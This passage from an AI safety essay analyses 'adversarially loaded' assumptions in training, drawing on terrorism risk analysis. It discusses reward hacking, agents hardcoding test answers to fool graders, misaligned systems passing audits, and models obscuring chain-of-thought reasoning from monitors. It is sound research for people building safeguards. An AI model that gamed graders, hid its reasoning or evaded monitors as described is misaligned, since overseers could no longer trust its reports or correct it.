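Old records can also mislead because they mix strong and weak attempts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented history of two methods of attack, used by a group with both elite and ordinary members:

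| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works about twice as well as method A for both kinds of attacker, but it looks weaker in the bottom row because nearly all the attackers who tried it were ordinary. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is the greater danger. If the defender then strengthens the protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double.

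A low rate of grader exploits can mislead in the same way if most of the attempts came from weak models. Breaking the record down by model would reveal this if strong models have made enough attempts. In Brown and Cox's example, elite attackers tried method B only 11 times, and a developer with 11 runs of a new model would have a very uncertain estimate of its exploit rate.

The record can also be too pessimistic, which counts against premise 3. Developers repair the gaps they find, so many of last year's failures may no longer be possible. But we can infer little from these repairs about the gaps that last year's models were too weak to find, and those are the gaps that matter for a stronger model. In most cases where capability is rising quickly, past success probably overstates reliability, by an amount that depends on how much developers have repaired since.

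### Hidden failures and clustered failures

Selection can make loaded failures harder to detect. As METR pointed out, penalizing the exploits that developers catch favours those they miss. Inspection doesn't make hardware faults harder to detect. Still, neutral failures can be hidden too, since silent data corruption leaves no error message, and loaded failures are sometimes conspicuous, as when METR caught some of o3's hacks because the scores were implausibly good.

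A hidden failure does more harm than a visible one because it lasts longer. Suppose developers would notice a failure of Plan X after three days and of Plan Y after 90, and that harm is proportional to that time. Plan X then has an expected 0.18 days of failure (5.9% of 3) and Plan Y has 0.9 (1% of 90), so Plan Y would be the worse choice today, before any growth in capability. A developer should count this difference as part of the harm, without adjusting the probability.

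Whether clustered failures are worse depends on how the assumptions fit together. When safeguards back one another up, harm requires all of them to fail, so a shared weakness is dangerous. Plan X, by contrast, fails if any one of its three assumptions fails. If they always failed together, the plan would fail only 2% of the time instead of 5.9%. The second half of premise 4 is therefore a reason to distrust layers of safeguards that one search can defeat together, but not a reason to add weight to every loaded assumption.

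### Counting the same risk twice

The strongest objection to the conclusion is that it can count the same growth in risk twice. Suppose a team has already worked out that Plan Y will fail 9.2% of the time with the next generation of models. If the team then multiplies the odds by ten because the assumption is loaded, it gets 50%, which is the right figure for the generation after that.

A loaded assumption therefore deserves less trust than a neutral assumption with the same record. But if both are equally likely to fail in use, the loaded one deserves no less trust unless its failures do more damage. Read this way, the argument justifies correcting the estimated probability of failure, but not a permanent penalty.

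Uncertainty about growth can raise the estimated failure rate, which can look like a penalty but isn't one. Suppose the team thinks Y's odds of failure are equally likely to stay the same or to grow a hundredfold in the next generation. Tenfold growth is the natural middle guess, and it gives a failure rate of 9.2%. But the two possibilities give 1% and 50%, so the team should use their average of about 26%, which is almost three times as high. This happens because a low probability has much more room to rise than to fall. The effect disappears after two generations in this example, because the possibilities are then 1% and 99%, and their average of 50% matches the middle guess.

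Another objection is that ordinary failures can be just as catastrophic. The reversed reward sign at OpenAI and the unnoticed internet connection in Anthropic's tests were both mistakes that no training algorithm had searched for. A team that focuses on violations an optimizer would find may miss the next ordinary mistake.

Neutral assumptions also matter more as optimizers improve, because a stronger optimizer is more likely to exploit any that are false. If a check halves the chance of a gap in the tests, it removes 100 times as much risk when training is certain to find a gap as when training has only a 1% chance of finding one. So a developer who worries about strong optimizers has a reason to spend more on dull factual checks, such as reading test code and confirming network settings.

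### Three rules for weighing them

Developers could put the argument into practice in at least three ways. They could treat a loaded assumption as false until somebody shows otherwise. They could estimate how often it will fail at the capability they expect in use, and add nothing further. Or they could apply a fixed surcharge to its measured failure rate, for example by multiplying the odds by three or ten. The rules choose differently between Plan X, which always fails 5.9% of the time, and Plan Y:

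| | Today's model | One generation later | Two generations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate of Plan Y | 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| False until shown otherwise | X | X | X |
| Estimate at the capability in use | Y | X | X |
| Surcharge: today's odds × 3 | Y | Y | Y |
| Surcharge: today's odds × 10 | X | X | X |

Only the estimate picks the safer plan every time, but the table gives it the right growth rate for free.

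#### False until shown otherwise

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris examined the case for the most cautious rule, having just noticed that he had been mixing up two reasons for expecting the worst. One is that something is optimizing against us. If an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss. Shlegeris thinks worst-case reasoning is right here, even if only a few of the possible actions would be disastrous.

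The other reason is that most of the options are bad, even though nothing is looking for bad ones. Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce a deceptive system simply because there are more ways to be deceptive than to be robustly aligned. Shlegeris replies that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "isn't trying to kill you". If half of the policies it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of getting one. The risk depends on how common the dangerous policies are, because a dangerous system that nobody creates can't do anything.

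This holds only if dangerous policies score no better than aligned ones, since strong selection amplifies even a small advantage. Shlegeris's point therefore applies to deceptive systems that merely pass training, but not to reward hacking, where counting how often a policy arises by chance would understate the danger.

His remaining reasons mostly concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though few messages are intercepted, because a method that is secure under this assumption also works in every easier case. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. Shlegeris also suggests working on the problems where progress makes the most difference. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, a little progress raises it most when it is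 50%, about 25 times as much as when it is 1% or 99%. So someone who thinks disaster is unlikely might study unusually bad scenarios without expecting them to happen.

He adds that a list of individually unlikely scenarios can be worth working through. He doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels training data, but thinks there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1% chance and they were independent, there would be a 9.5% chance of at least one happening. He also mentions that plans tend to be too optimistic.

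At Mary Phuong's suggestion, Shlegeris separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. The cautious rule is easier to defend as an answer to the second question. As a statement of belief, it is wrong about Plan Y today, where following it means choosing a plan that fails 5.9% of the time over one that fails 1% of the time. And if every available plan has a loaded assumption, the rule excludes them all and gives a developer no way to pick the least bad.

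The rule is more useful when it is clear what evidence would lift it. Shlegeris says that an opponent who calls a feared action far-fetched must show that there is no adversarial selection, that bad actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. These correspond closely to the conditions of gain, reach and search. The coding agent's developers could satisfy the rule by showing that the agent can't write to the test files and that no incorrect program it could find would pass the tests.

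#### Estimate and add nothing

An estimate at the expected capability avoids both the needless caution and the double counting, but it is hard to make. Developers can measure how exploit rates have grown over past generations, but only for exploits they noticed, and the next generation may differ in training as well as ability.

The team making the estimate may also hope to ship Plan Y. If so, it controls the estimate, benefits from a low one, and can try several ways of calculating it. "Y's odds will grow slowly" then meets all three conditions for a loaded assumption, with the team as the optimizer. A wrong estimate could go unnoticed until the new model is in use.

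#### A fixed surcharge

A surcharge leaves less room for such wishful estimating, because the team can't adjust the factor for each plan. But someone must set the factor, and a value below 6.2 favours Plan Y while a higher one favours Plan X. Whatever the value, a surcharge applied to the same record gives the same answer whether the model is slightly or vastly better.

A surcharge also depends on how people write their assumptions down. Yudkowsky's character Coral replaced "Nobody can guess the password" with several checkable claims, which improved the argument. If each loaded claim carried its own surcharge, the careful version would look riskier than the vague one. A team could lower its total by merging claims or labelling them neutral. A surcharge may still be a reasonable stopgap where nobody has data on growth, as long as it applies to the whole plan and the team replaces it with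 an estimate when the data arrive.

### The same dispute in terrorism risk analysis

Terrorism analysts have argued over these rules with large budgets at stake. In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. The first DHS assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree, a method that engineers developed for nuclear accidents and similar failures. An event tree breaks an attack into steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. Specialists supplied these probabilities, including those of the terrorists' own choices.

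A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It considered random variables appropriate for natural disasters, but called treating terrorists' decisions purely that way a fundamental problem. The assessment based its probabilities on past events, while terrorists plan ahead and keep adjusting to weaknesses in the defences. The committee wanted DHS to calculate the probability of each choice from what the attacker wants and knows, instead of using an expert's guess. It advised the government not to use the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

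The National Research Council committee offered three replacements. The first was a decision tree in which the terrorist picks whatever maximizes the expected damage. The second was a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging response, and the defender limits the harm with what is already in place. The third was a game-theoretic model with random variation in the expected consequences. The committee admitted that the three-stage model is very conservative, because the defender must prepare for the worst possible attack, but added, "But that is what good management does." An attacker with some other aim would do no more damage than the model predicts.

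DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said the specialists had already considered the terrorists' aims and intelligence when they gave their probabilities, and recalled that one committee member had argued at a meeting that this was possible. It also objected that two of the proposed models assume an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most harm, when the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack after a decade of modelling. DHS argued that what matters is what the terrorists think will happen, and that the data to estimate this do not exist. It added that a simpler analysis, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75–80% of the event tree's rankings. But agreement between two analyses by the same department is weak evidence that either would predict an attacker's choice.

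DHS's objection also applies to AI. Training can miss the best exploit because it finds only those the policy tries. A model of the worst possible attacker would therefore overstate the danger from a weak policy, as DHS says it does for terrorists. The objection becomes less convincing as the policy gets better at working out what the grader will accept.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, also argued that spending can be misdirected by the formula many agencies use to set priorities, in which risk is the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the damage. One flaw is that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose a gate is open on half of all days and an attacker strikes on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a successful attack on a quarter of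 days, but if the attacker strikes only when the gate is open, he succeeds on half. The difference of a quarter is the covariance between the attack and the weakness, the same quantity that determines how fast selection spreads a violation.

According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose one accordingly.

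Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the older method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. As Brown and Cox quote them, they saw no fundamental difference between probabilities for terrorists and probabilities for natural or engineered systems, because all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since Steven Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Gerald Brown had served on the committee that condemned it.

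Brown and Cox answered that an attacker can read the estimate and act on it. If he avoids the two attacks experts rank as most likely, because he expects the defender to be ready for them, the ranking makes itself wrong. If he copies the experts' top choice, any ranking will come true, even a random one. Earthquake forecasts have neither problem, because a forecast doesn't affect whether an earthquake happens.

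Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the attacker can still do his own research. In Brown and Cox's example, he can choose attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing them to 200,000 at either. A conventional analyst would predict attack B and recommend protecting only its target.

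Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and uses B if it would and A if it wouldn't. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000, because it also covers the case in which he switches to A. If he can't find this out, protecting B alone still saves 540,000, but protecting both saves only 480,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, even though the experts' probabilities for A and B are the same in both cases.

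Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Protecting B alone leaves 180,000 expected deaths with research and 60,000 without it. Protecting both leaves 144,000 with research and 120,000 without it, so the rule favors protecting both. Like the rule that treats a loaded assumption as false, it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is.

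Readers of Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* (2010) briefly had this disagreement. One pointed out that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, but that one that killed a million Americans would raise that year's risk of death from terrorism to about one in 300. Another replied, "Saying it might happen does not a risk analysis make."

*Adversarial risk analysis* aims to account for the attacker's reasoning without always assuming the worst. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem and assigns probabilities to the unknowns, such as the attacker's aims, resources and information. Solving the problem for many combinations of these unknowns gives a probability for each attack, which the defender uses to choose a defence. In Brown and Cox's example, the only unknown is whether the attacker can research B. If the defender thinks the chance is q, protecting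 both targets saves 480,000 + 96,000q lives on average. This is more than the 540,000 saved by protecting B alone if q is above 62.5%.

For an AI developer, q would be the chance that the policy can work out which exploits the grader will accept. Estimating q is more practical for AI than for terrorism, because developers can give the model a grader and see what it finds, and nobody can run that experiment on a terrorist group. The experiment works only on models that already exist, so a developer would still have to guess q for Plan Y two generations from now.

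## How to identify adversarially loaded assumptions and relieve them

Developers can only give a loaded assumption the right weight once they know it is loaded. To find out, they need a written list of their assumptions, such as the seven for the coding agent, and a list of the optimizers that might act on them. For the coding agent, the optimizers include the training algorithm, the agent at work on a task, outsiders, and the team that chooses which version to ship.

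Some searches are easy to overlook because they leave the model unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an optimizer repeatedly revised a model's instructions. One revision raised a judging model's approval rate for the explanations the model wrote from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because they now used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system became no more precise at finding defects. A team that revises its prompts this way should add that process to the list.

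### Four questions

For each pair of an assumption and an optimizer, the developers ask four questions:

1. Can this optimizer make the assumption fail, or exploit it if it is already false?
2. Would its score rise if the assumption failed?
3. How many attempts does it get, and does it earn partial credit along the way?
4. Would a violation show up as a worse score?

The first three questions test for reach, gain and search. The search question needs a separate answer for each system, even when two systems share a grader. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) accordingly classifies research systems both by their evaluator and by how aggressively they search against it.

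The fourth question separates protected assumptions from neutral ones. When a neutral assumption fails, as with planted training data, the developers won't learn of it from the score, so they need a separate check.

Seven assumptions and four optimizers make 28 pairs. Most take a minute, because the optimizer obviously has no reach or nothing to gain.

### Rating alignment methods by ability and incentive

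FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, applied two of these questions to whole families of alignment methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most such methods use a helper, a second AI system that trains or checks the main one. The authors rated how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have:

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
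|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, where a system consults copies of itself and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
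| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasons behind them are clear. A reward model or an AI overseer supplies the training signal, so fooling it raises the score directly. Imitation rewards only matching recorded behaviour, so the closest thing to reward hacking is overfitting to the recordings. A system that consults copies of itself knows their weaknesses well, which explains the high rating for ability, but it gains nothing by asking them questions they will get wrong. An auditing tool gives no training signal, and the main system usually knows little about the tests and cannot practise on them.

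The auditing tool's rating depends on how developers use it. FAR.AI's researchers expect that companies will be reluctant to throw away an expensive system because it failed one audit, and will instead adjust the training and try again. This gives the system several attempts at the same audit. One member of the team, a Go player, could frequently beat a strong Go program after spending only a few games adapting a known winning strategy.

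The table relies on the assumption that helpers have exploitable weaknesses, and some of the evidence for this also comes from Go. The researchers had trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. The researchers estimated only a 20% chance that anyone would make AI systems robust to such attacks before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen.

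A commenter objected that the reward model used in reinforcement learning does not need to be robust. If people keep rating the system's latest answers, they will see the answers that fool the reward model and rate them low, and those ratings will correct the reward model. Its weaknesses would then only increase the number of human ratings needed, and larger models seemed to need fewer. The commenter also thought that a hacked reward model would mostly produce a worse product, which companies have a commercial reason to fix.

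One author agreed up to a point. He expected trouble when developers push a system well past human ability, because that takes far more training and people could not supply ratings fast enough. He worried most that mistakenly rewarding bad behaviour, even for a while, might strengthen a part of the system that works against its developers. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

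The measurements of reward hacking since 2025 do not settle this exchange, because they mostly come from coding agents graded by automated tests, while the commenter was defending training in which people keep correcting the grader. They do show that commercial incentives had not eliminated reward hacking by 2026.

Other commenters questioned the low ratings. One objection was that an agent that learned to imitate people while acting among them might install surveillance, or make people more predictable, so that they became easier to imitate. The author replied that an agent would be rewarded for this if it were scored live on matching what a person does next, but not if it imitated a fixed set of recordings. The class that imitation belongs to therefore depends on how it is scored. Another commenter noted that an audit matters to a misaligned system whenever the result decides whether developers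 retrain or release it. The author had already conceded this in the post for systems that understand their situation and have long-term aims.

### Obstacles and anti-goals

Engineers who write software requirements have a more systematic way to find the optimizers. They start from goals, such as "only authorised people know an account's number and PIN", and break each one down until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each part. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) warned that the resulting assumptions about how people and machines behave are often too ideal. They proposed searching for *obstacles* to the goals. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if O and the known facts about the setting together imply that G fails, and those facts do not rule O out.

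Axel van Lamsweerde argued that this analysis was too limited for attacks, partly because it could badly misjudge likelihood (*Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, 2004). An analyst studying the collision warnings of an air traffic control system might never think of several planes hitting adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or might consider it extremely unlikely. The conclusion may be completely different once the analysis includes terrorists who would cause such crashes to destroy symbols of economic power.

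He therefore added *anti-goals*, the goals of an attacker, including the obstacles an attacker would create on purpose. His procedure has six steps, which mostly follow from three questions. The analyst negates a security goal and asks who would benefit, then asks why that person would want it, which often leads to a broader aim and other ways of achieving it. Finally, the analyst asks how the attacker could achieve it, and keeps breaking the answer down until every item is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software.

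In his example of a web bank, the negated goal is that an unauthorised person knows an account's number and PIN. Those who might benefit include thieves, hackers and the bank's own quality assurance team. Asking how this could happen revealed two matching weaknesses. The usual limit on wrong PINs for one account addressed only one of them. The other required a separate limit on searches across many accounts, and researchers had already reported a real attack of that kind.

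Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues had used goal analysis in more than 25 industrial projects, but had tried anti-goals in only four case studies. He left open when to stop the cycle of threats and countermeasures, and how to assign probabilities to the threats.

Anti-goals also apply to AI training if we replace "who would benefit?" with "whose score would rise?", since a training algorithm has no wishes. Asking this still leads us to an optimizer, and it leads us to insiders, such as the development team or the bank's own staff, as readily as to outsiders.

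### The coding agent's seven assumptions

The four questions give these classes for the coding agent:

| Assumption | Training algorithm | The agent at work | Outsiders | The team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy will not exploit the grader | Loaded | Loaded, if it aims for a pass | Mostly neutral | Loaded, if it compares versions on the same tests |
| Training tasks resemble real use | Neutral | Neutral | Loaded, once they can send requests | Loaded, if a narrow set of tasks improves its results |
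| The chips compute correctly | Mostly protected | Neutral, until it can run its own programs on them | Loaded, if they share a chip | Mostly protected |
| No route to outside systems | Loaded, if outside help raises scores | Loaded, if outside help makes the task easier | Loaded | Loaded, if a connection saves work |
| Outsiders have not tampered with the data | Neutral | Neutral | Loaded, while data come from the public web | Neutral, if test results stay the same |
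| Good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour in use | Loaded, if test results feed back into training | Loaded, if it can recognise a test and gains by acting differently | Loaded, if they planted hidden behaviour | Loaded, if it revises the agent until it passes |
| The reward code has no bug | Cannot add a bug, but can reinforce the use of one | Cannot add a bug, but can find one | Neutral, unless they contribute code | Loaded, for bugs that flatter the results |

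Only the assumption about the grader is loaded under almost any arrangement. Whether most of the others are loaded depends on a condition that can change even if nobody changes the assumption.

The chips are the clearest example. An agent that only edits text files cannot affect them, but permission to run its own programs on a GPU gives it a way to. That permission might look like a routine convenience for tasks that need fast numerical code.

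How well isolation holds depends on the tasks. An agent that can solve its tasks with the files it has gains little from an outside connection. The ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks had much more to gain from one.

The assumption that tests predict behaviour in use becomes adversarially loaded when someone starts to act on the results. Suppose a flawed agent has a 5% chance of passing the trial tasks by luck, and the team revises and retests it after every failure until it passes. The tests don't get any worse, but if the revisions do nothing to fix the flaw, the repeated attempts give the agent a 40% chance of passing within ten rounds.

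A developer can also relieve an assumption by limiting outsiders' ability to violate it. If the developer trains only on text its own staff wrote, outsiders have almost no way to violate the fifth assumption, but the developer gives up a great deal of data. Releasing the model to the public increases the pressure on the second assumption, because users can then look for requests unlike anything in training.

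The table therefore needs updating whenever the agent gets a new tool, a check first influences a decision, a new group of people gains access, or a more capable model replaces the old one.

### Raising the pressure in steps

The classes in the table are predictions, and developers can test some of them by increasing selection in steps and counting the violations at each step. By the covariance rule, the count should rise for a loaded assumption, stay level for a neutral one and fall for a protected one.

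For the coding agent, the developers could generate 256 attempts at each of 50 tasks. For each task, they would pick the highest-scoring attempt out of one, four, 16, 64 and all 256, breaking ties at random, and check each pick for violations. The check must use something other than the score, such as a human reviewer or a log of which files the agent opened. As a control, they would repeat the exercise with random picks. If violations also become more common among random picks as the number of attempts grows, something is wrong with the test.

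Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 exploits the grader and that exploits outscore everything else. The picks would then be exploits at these rates:

| Attempts to choose from | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of picks that are exploits | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |

This also saves reviewing time. A reviewer would find 0.05 exploits on average in 50 random attempts and about 11 in the 50 picks from the last step. The agent still has to make all 12,800 attempts, but nobody has to read most of them.

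The steps have to go far enough. Wahi gives a small worked example with five possible outputs, in which the two that the grader overrates most are rare at first. Applying his formula for picking the best of n outputs gives the following true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Outputs to choose from | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of the pick | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

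A developer who stopped at eight would have seen only improvement. When Wahi makes the grader overrate the most common output instead, quality falls from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under its conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as this kind of selection increases. So if quality has risen and then begun to fall, more selection will not raise it again, but a steady rise does not show that a decline is far away.

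Picking from a fixed pool leaves out what the agent would learn in training. A closer test is to do several short training runs and measure quality independently throughout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this with an exact grader and several deliberately weakened copies. Every run lasted 150 steps and started from the same model, which scored 0.731 on held-out test items. Training on the exact grader raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. When the model was trained on a copy with a gap in its check for sufficiency, it learned to pad its answers, and its true score fell to 0.667 while the weakened grader gave it 0.940.

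The experiment is informative because the run on the exact grader shows that the model could improve and that training itself did not cause the decline. A fourth type of gap did no harm, so not every gap in a grader becomes a loaded assumption that training exploits. Most developers lack an exact grader for the work they care about. They could run this experiment on tasks with checkable answers, but would have to argue separately that the result carries over to tasks without them.

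### What these methods miss

The questions and the test both start from a list of assumptions. The one that fails may not be on the list, because designers tend to leave out assumptions they have never seen fail. Nobody seems to have listed "every task has a solution" as an assumption of the ExploitGym evaluation's security. Thompson would have had no reason to write down that unconnected cells do not affect one another.

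One partial remedy is to read the highest-scoring attempts and ask what each one relied on, which can reveal unstated assumptions. Another is to include a *canary*, an item used only to reveal that something has gone wrong. Wahi describes test cases with deliberately wrong reference answers, which ordinary reasoning should not produce. If the system gives one of these answers, it may have had access to the reference answers, and developers should investigate. A canary can therefore expose a leak through a route that nobody had listed. It can also miss a leak, or be triggered by a coincidence or an unrelated bug, so Wahi treats it as a warning and not as proof of cheating.

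Stronger optimizers are harder to test for, because giving today's model more attempts reveals behaviour that it shows rarely, but a better model may do things that today's would almost never do. If today's model finds an exploit once in a trillion attempts, a test with a million attempts will almost certainly miss it, while a better model might find it on the first try. A rate that stays flat at every step shows only that the assumption held against the models and the amount of search in the test. To rely on the assumption beyond those conditions, developers need an argument about reach or gain that does not depend on the optimizer's skill, as in the Omni Test.

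The violations must also be visible to whoever counts them. If selection favours violations that a monitor misses, the measured rate can stay flat or fall while the true rate rises.

### Changing what is rewarded

Van Lamsweerde's method ends with a list of ways to respond to a threat. An engineer can remove the weakness, stop the attacker from observing or controlling it, give the job to a less vulnerable component, choose a different goal, or tolerate the attack and limit the damage. In AI training, the corresponding responses take away the optimizer's reach, gain or search. For example, read-only test files take away reach, and Wahi notes that such hard limits can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty.

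Changing the score removes the gain from violating the assumption, as Turner's proposed redesign aims to do for agents that pursue a grader's approval. Sometimes the pressure comes from a minor part of the score, which is easy to change. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* studies whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning after training. It sorts rewards into those that are aligned with readable reasoning, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it, which closely resemble our protected, neutral and loaded classes. In one task, the model had to track coin flips under a penalty for long reasoning, and it began to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. Dropping the penalty would relieve the assumption, but the reasoning would be longer and more expensive.

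A new reward also creates new assumptions. Developers could give partial credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible. Suppose an exploit would get past the grader half the time and earn a full point, with no penalty when it fails. Reporting then earns more than exploiting only if the credit is above half a point. But with that much credit, the agent also gains by reporting any solvable task on which its chance of success is below half. The developers have relieved "the policy will not exploit the grader" by putting pressure on "the agent gives up only when it should", though giving up too early usually does less harm than exploiting the grader.

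The most thorough change is to stop rewarding results and train the system to imitate people, but FAR.AI researchers point out that this limits it to roughly human performance.

### Keeping a check out of training

Not training on a check can also relieve the assumption that it works. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a worked example. Suppose 10% of available training methods produce an aligned system, and developers have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. Any misaligned system that fails the test needs only a small change to pass it.

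If the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects about 10% of the resulting systems to be aligned, as before, because training would make the small change that lets misaligned systems pass. The developers could instead save the test for the end, discard any system that fails, and start again with another method. Passing would then multiply the odds of alignment by nine, from 10:90 to even, so half of the systems that pass would be aligned.

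He compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people in the street to translate a sentence. The test works if the question comes as a surprise, but if a poster announces the question and a large prize, the first person to walk past can look up the answer.

Developers who use this method have to discard most of their training runs. Only 18% of systems pass the test in this example, so developers need five or six complete runs for each system they keep. Adding a second, independent test of equal quality would raise the share of aligned systems among those they keep to 90%, but they would then need about eleven runs for each one. Large training runs are so expensive that few developers would accept this without trying to repair the systems that failed. A team that repairs and retests is searching for a system that passes, as FAR.AI's researchers warned.

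The benefit also depends on what share of systems are aligned to begin with. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a system is aligned to just 2%. One reader pointed out that the training methods may succeed or fail together. If alignment is hard and none of them works, starting again achieves nothing.

MacDermott concludes that training on a detector of misalignment is doomed, but others find this too strong. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that every training objective already contains many rough measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are more useful held back. How well developers can still judge the result depends on which measures they leave out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on such measures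 can help produce the desired behaviour, and lists studies on both sides. A developer could train on the weaker checks and save the best one for the end, provided that it does not share their weaknesses.

Developers have tried harder to protect written reasoning than any other check. Models that reason in words before they answer have often revealed in that reasoning that they were cheating. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because training would teach the model to hide its thinking.

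That rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that, during the training of recent models, some graders had based rewards on transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence about whether this had done damage.

Keeping the reasoning away from graders may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found two ways that training on answers alone can make the reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each. In terms of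 the four questions, a check can be under pressure even if no score depends on it directly, because a score may depend on something correlated with it.

How much pressure matters depends on whether models can control their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that they do so poorly, but this result measures what the tested models can do and could change with new ones. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, a monitor that reads the text sees less of the model's reasoning, whether or not training targeted that text.

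### Limiting the search

A search that stops early finds fewer violations. Developers can cap the number of attempts, end training sooner, or penalize drift from the original model. However, the search also finds fewer good solutions, and it is hard to know where to stop without a second measure of quality.

This approach has only weak mathematical guarantees. Let d be the KL divergence from the original model, and suppose the grader's error always lies in a range of width M. Wahi shows that the average gap between the grader's score and true quality can then change by at most M√(d/2). If the score and quality are both between 0 and 1, M is at most 2. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would then require d ≤ 0.005 nats, while choosing the better of two outputs can produce a divergence of up to 0.19 nats. Gao and colleagues found that real graders usually do much better than this worst case,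 but this is an empirical result that the bound does not guarantee.

Distance from the original model is also a poor guide to which search is more dangerous. In another of Wahi's examples, one set of policies includes a policy about 20 times as far from the original model as any in a second set. Yet the second set allows more exploitation of the grader, because its small change happens to go towards the grader's error. So a limit on drift protects best when developers also know roughly where the errors are.

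FAR.AI's researchers suggest a different kind of limit for systems with an AI overseer, in which developers periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it under the current, corrected overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick. If the retrained system turned out very different from the one it replaced, that would be a sign that the replaced system had been exploiting a weakness. This would require repeating much of the training.

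### Secret randomness

Random choices that the optimizer cannot foresee can keep it from exploiting a rare weakness, as secret seeds do for hash tables. The agent described earlier passed its tests by returning the expected answers for the three dates they contained. If the grader instead waited until the agent had submitted its program, then picked three dates at random from a century, a program that stores answers for only three dates would pass about once in two trillion attempts.

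These dates only need to stay secret until the grader has used them, because the grader uses fresh ones each time. With a fixed set of hidden tests, the agent can gradually learn what the tests are from its scores. Fresh dates give this protection only if the agent has no access to the program that picks them.

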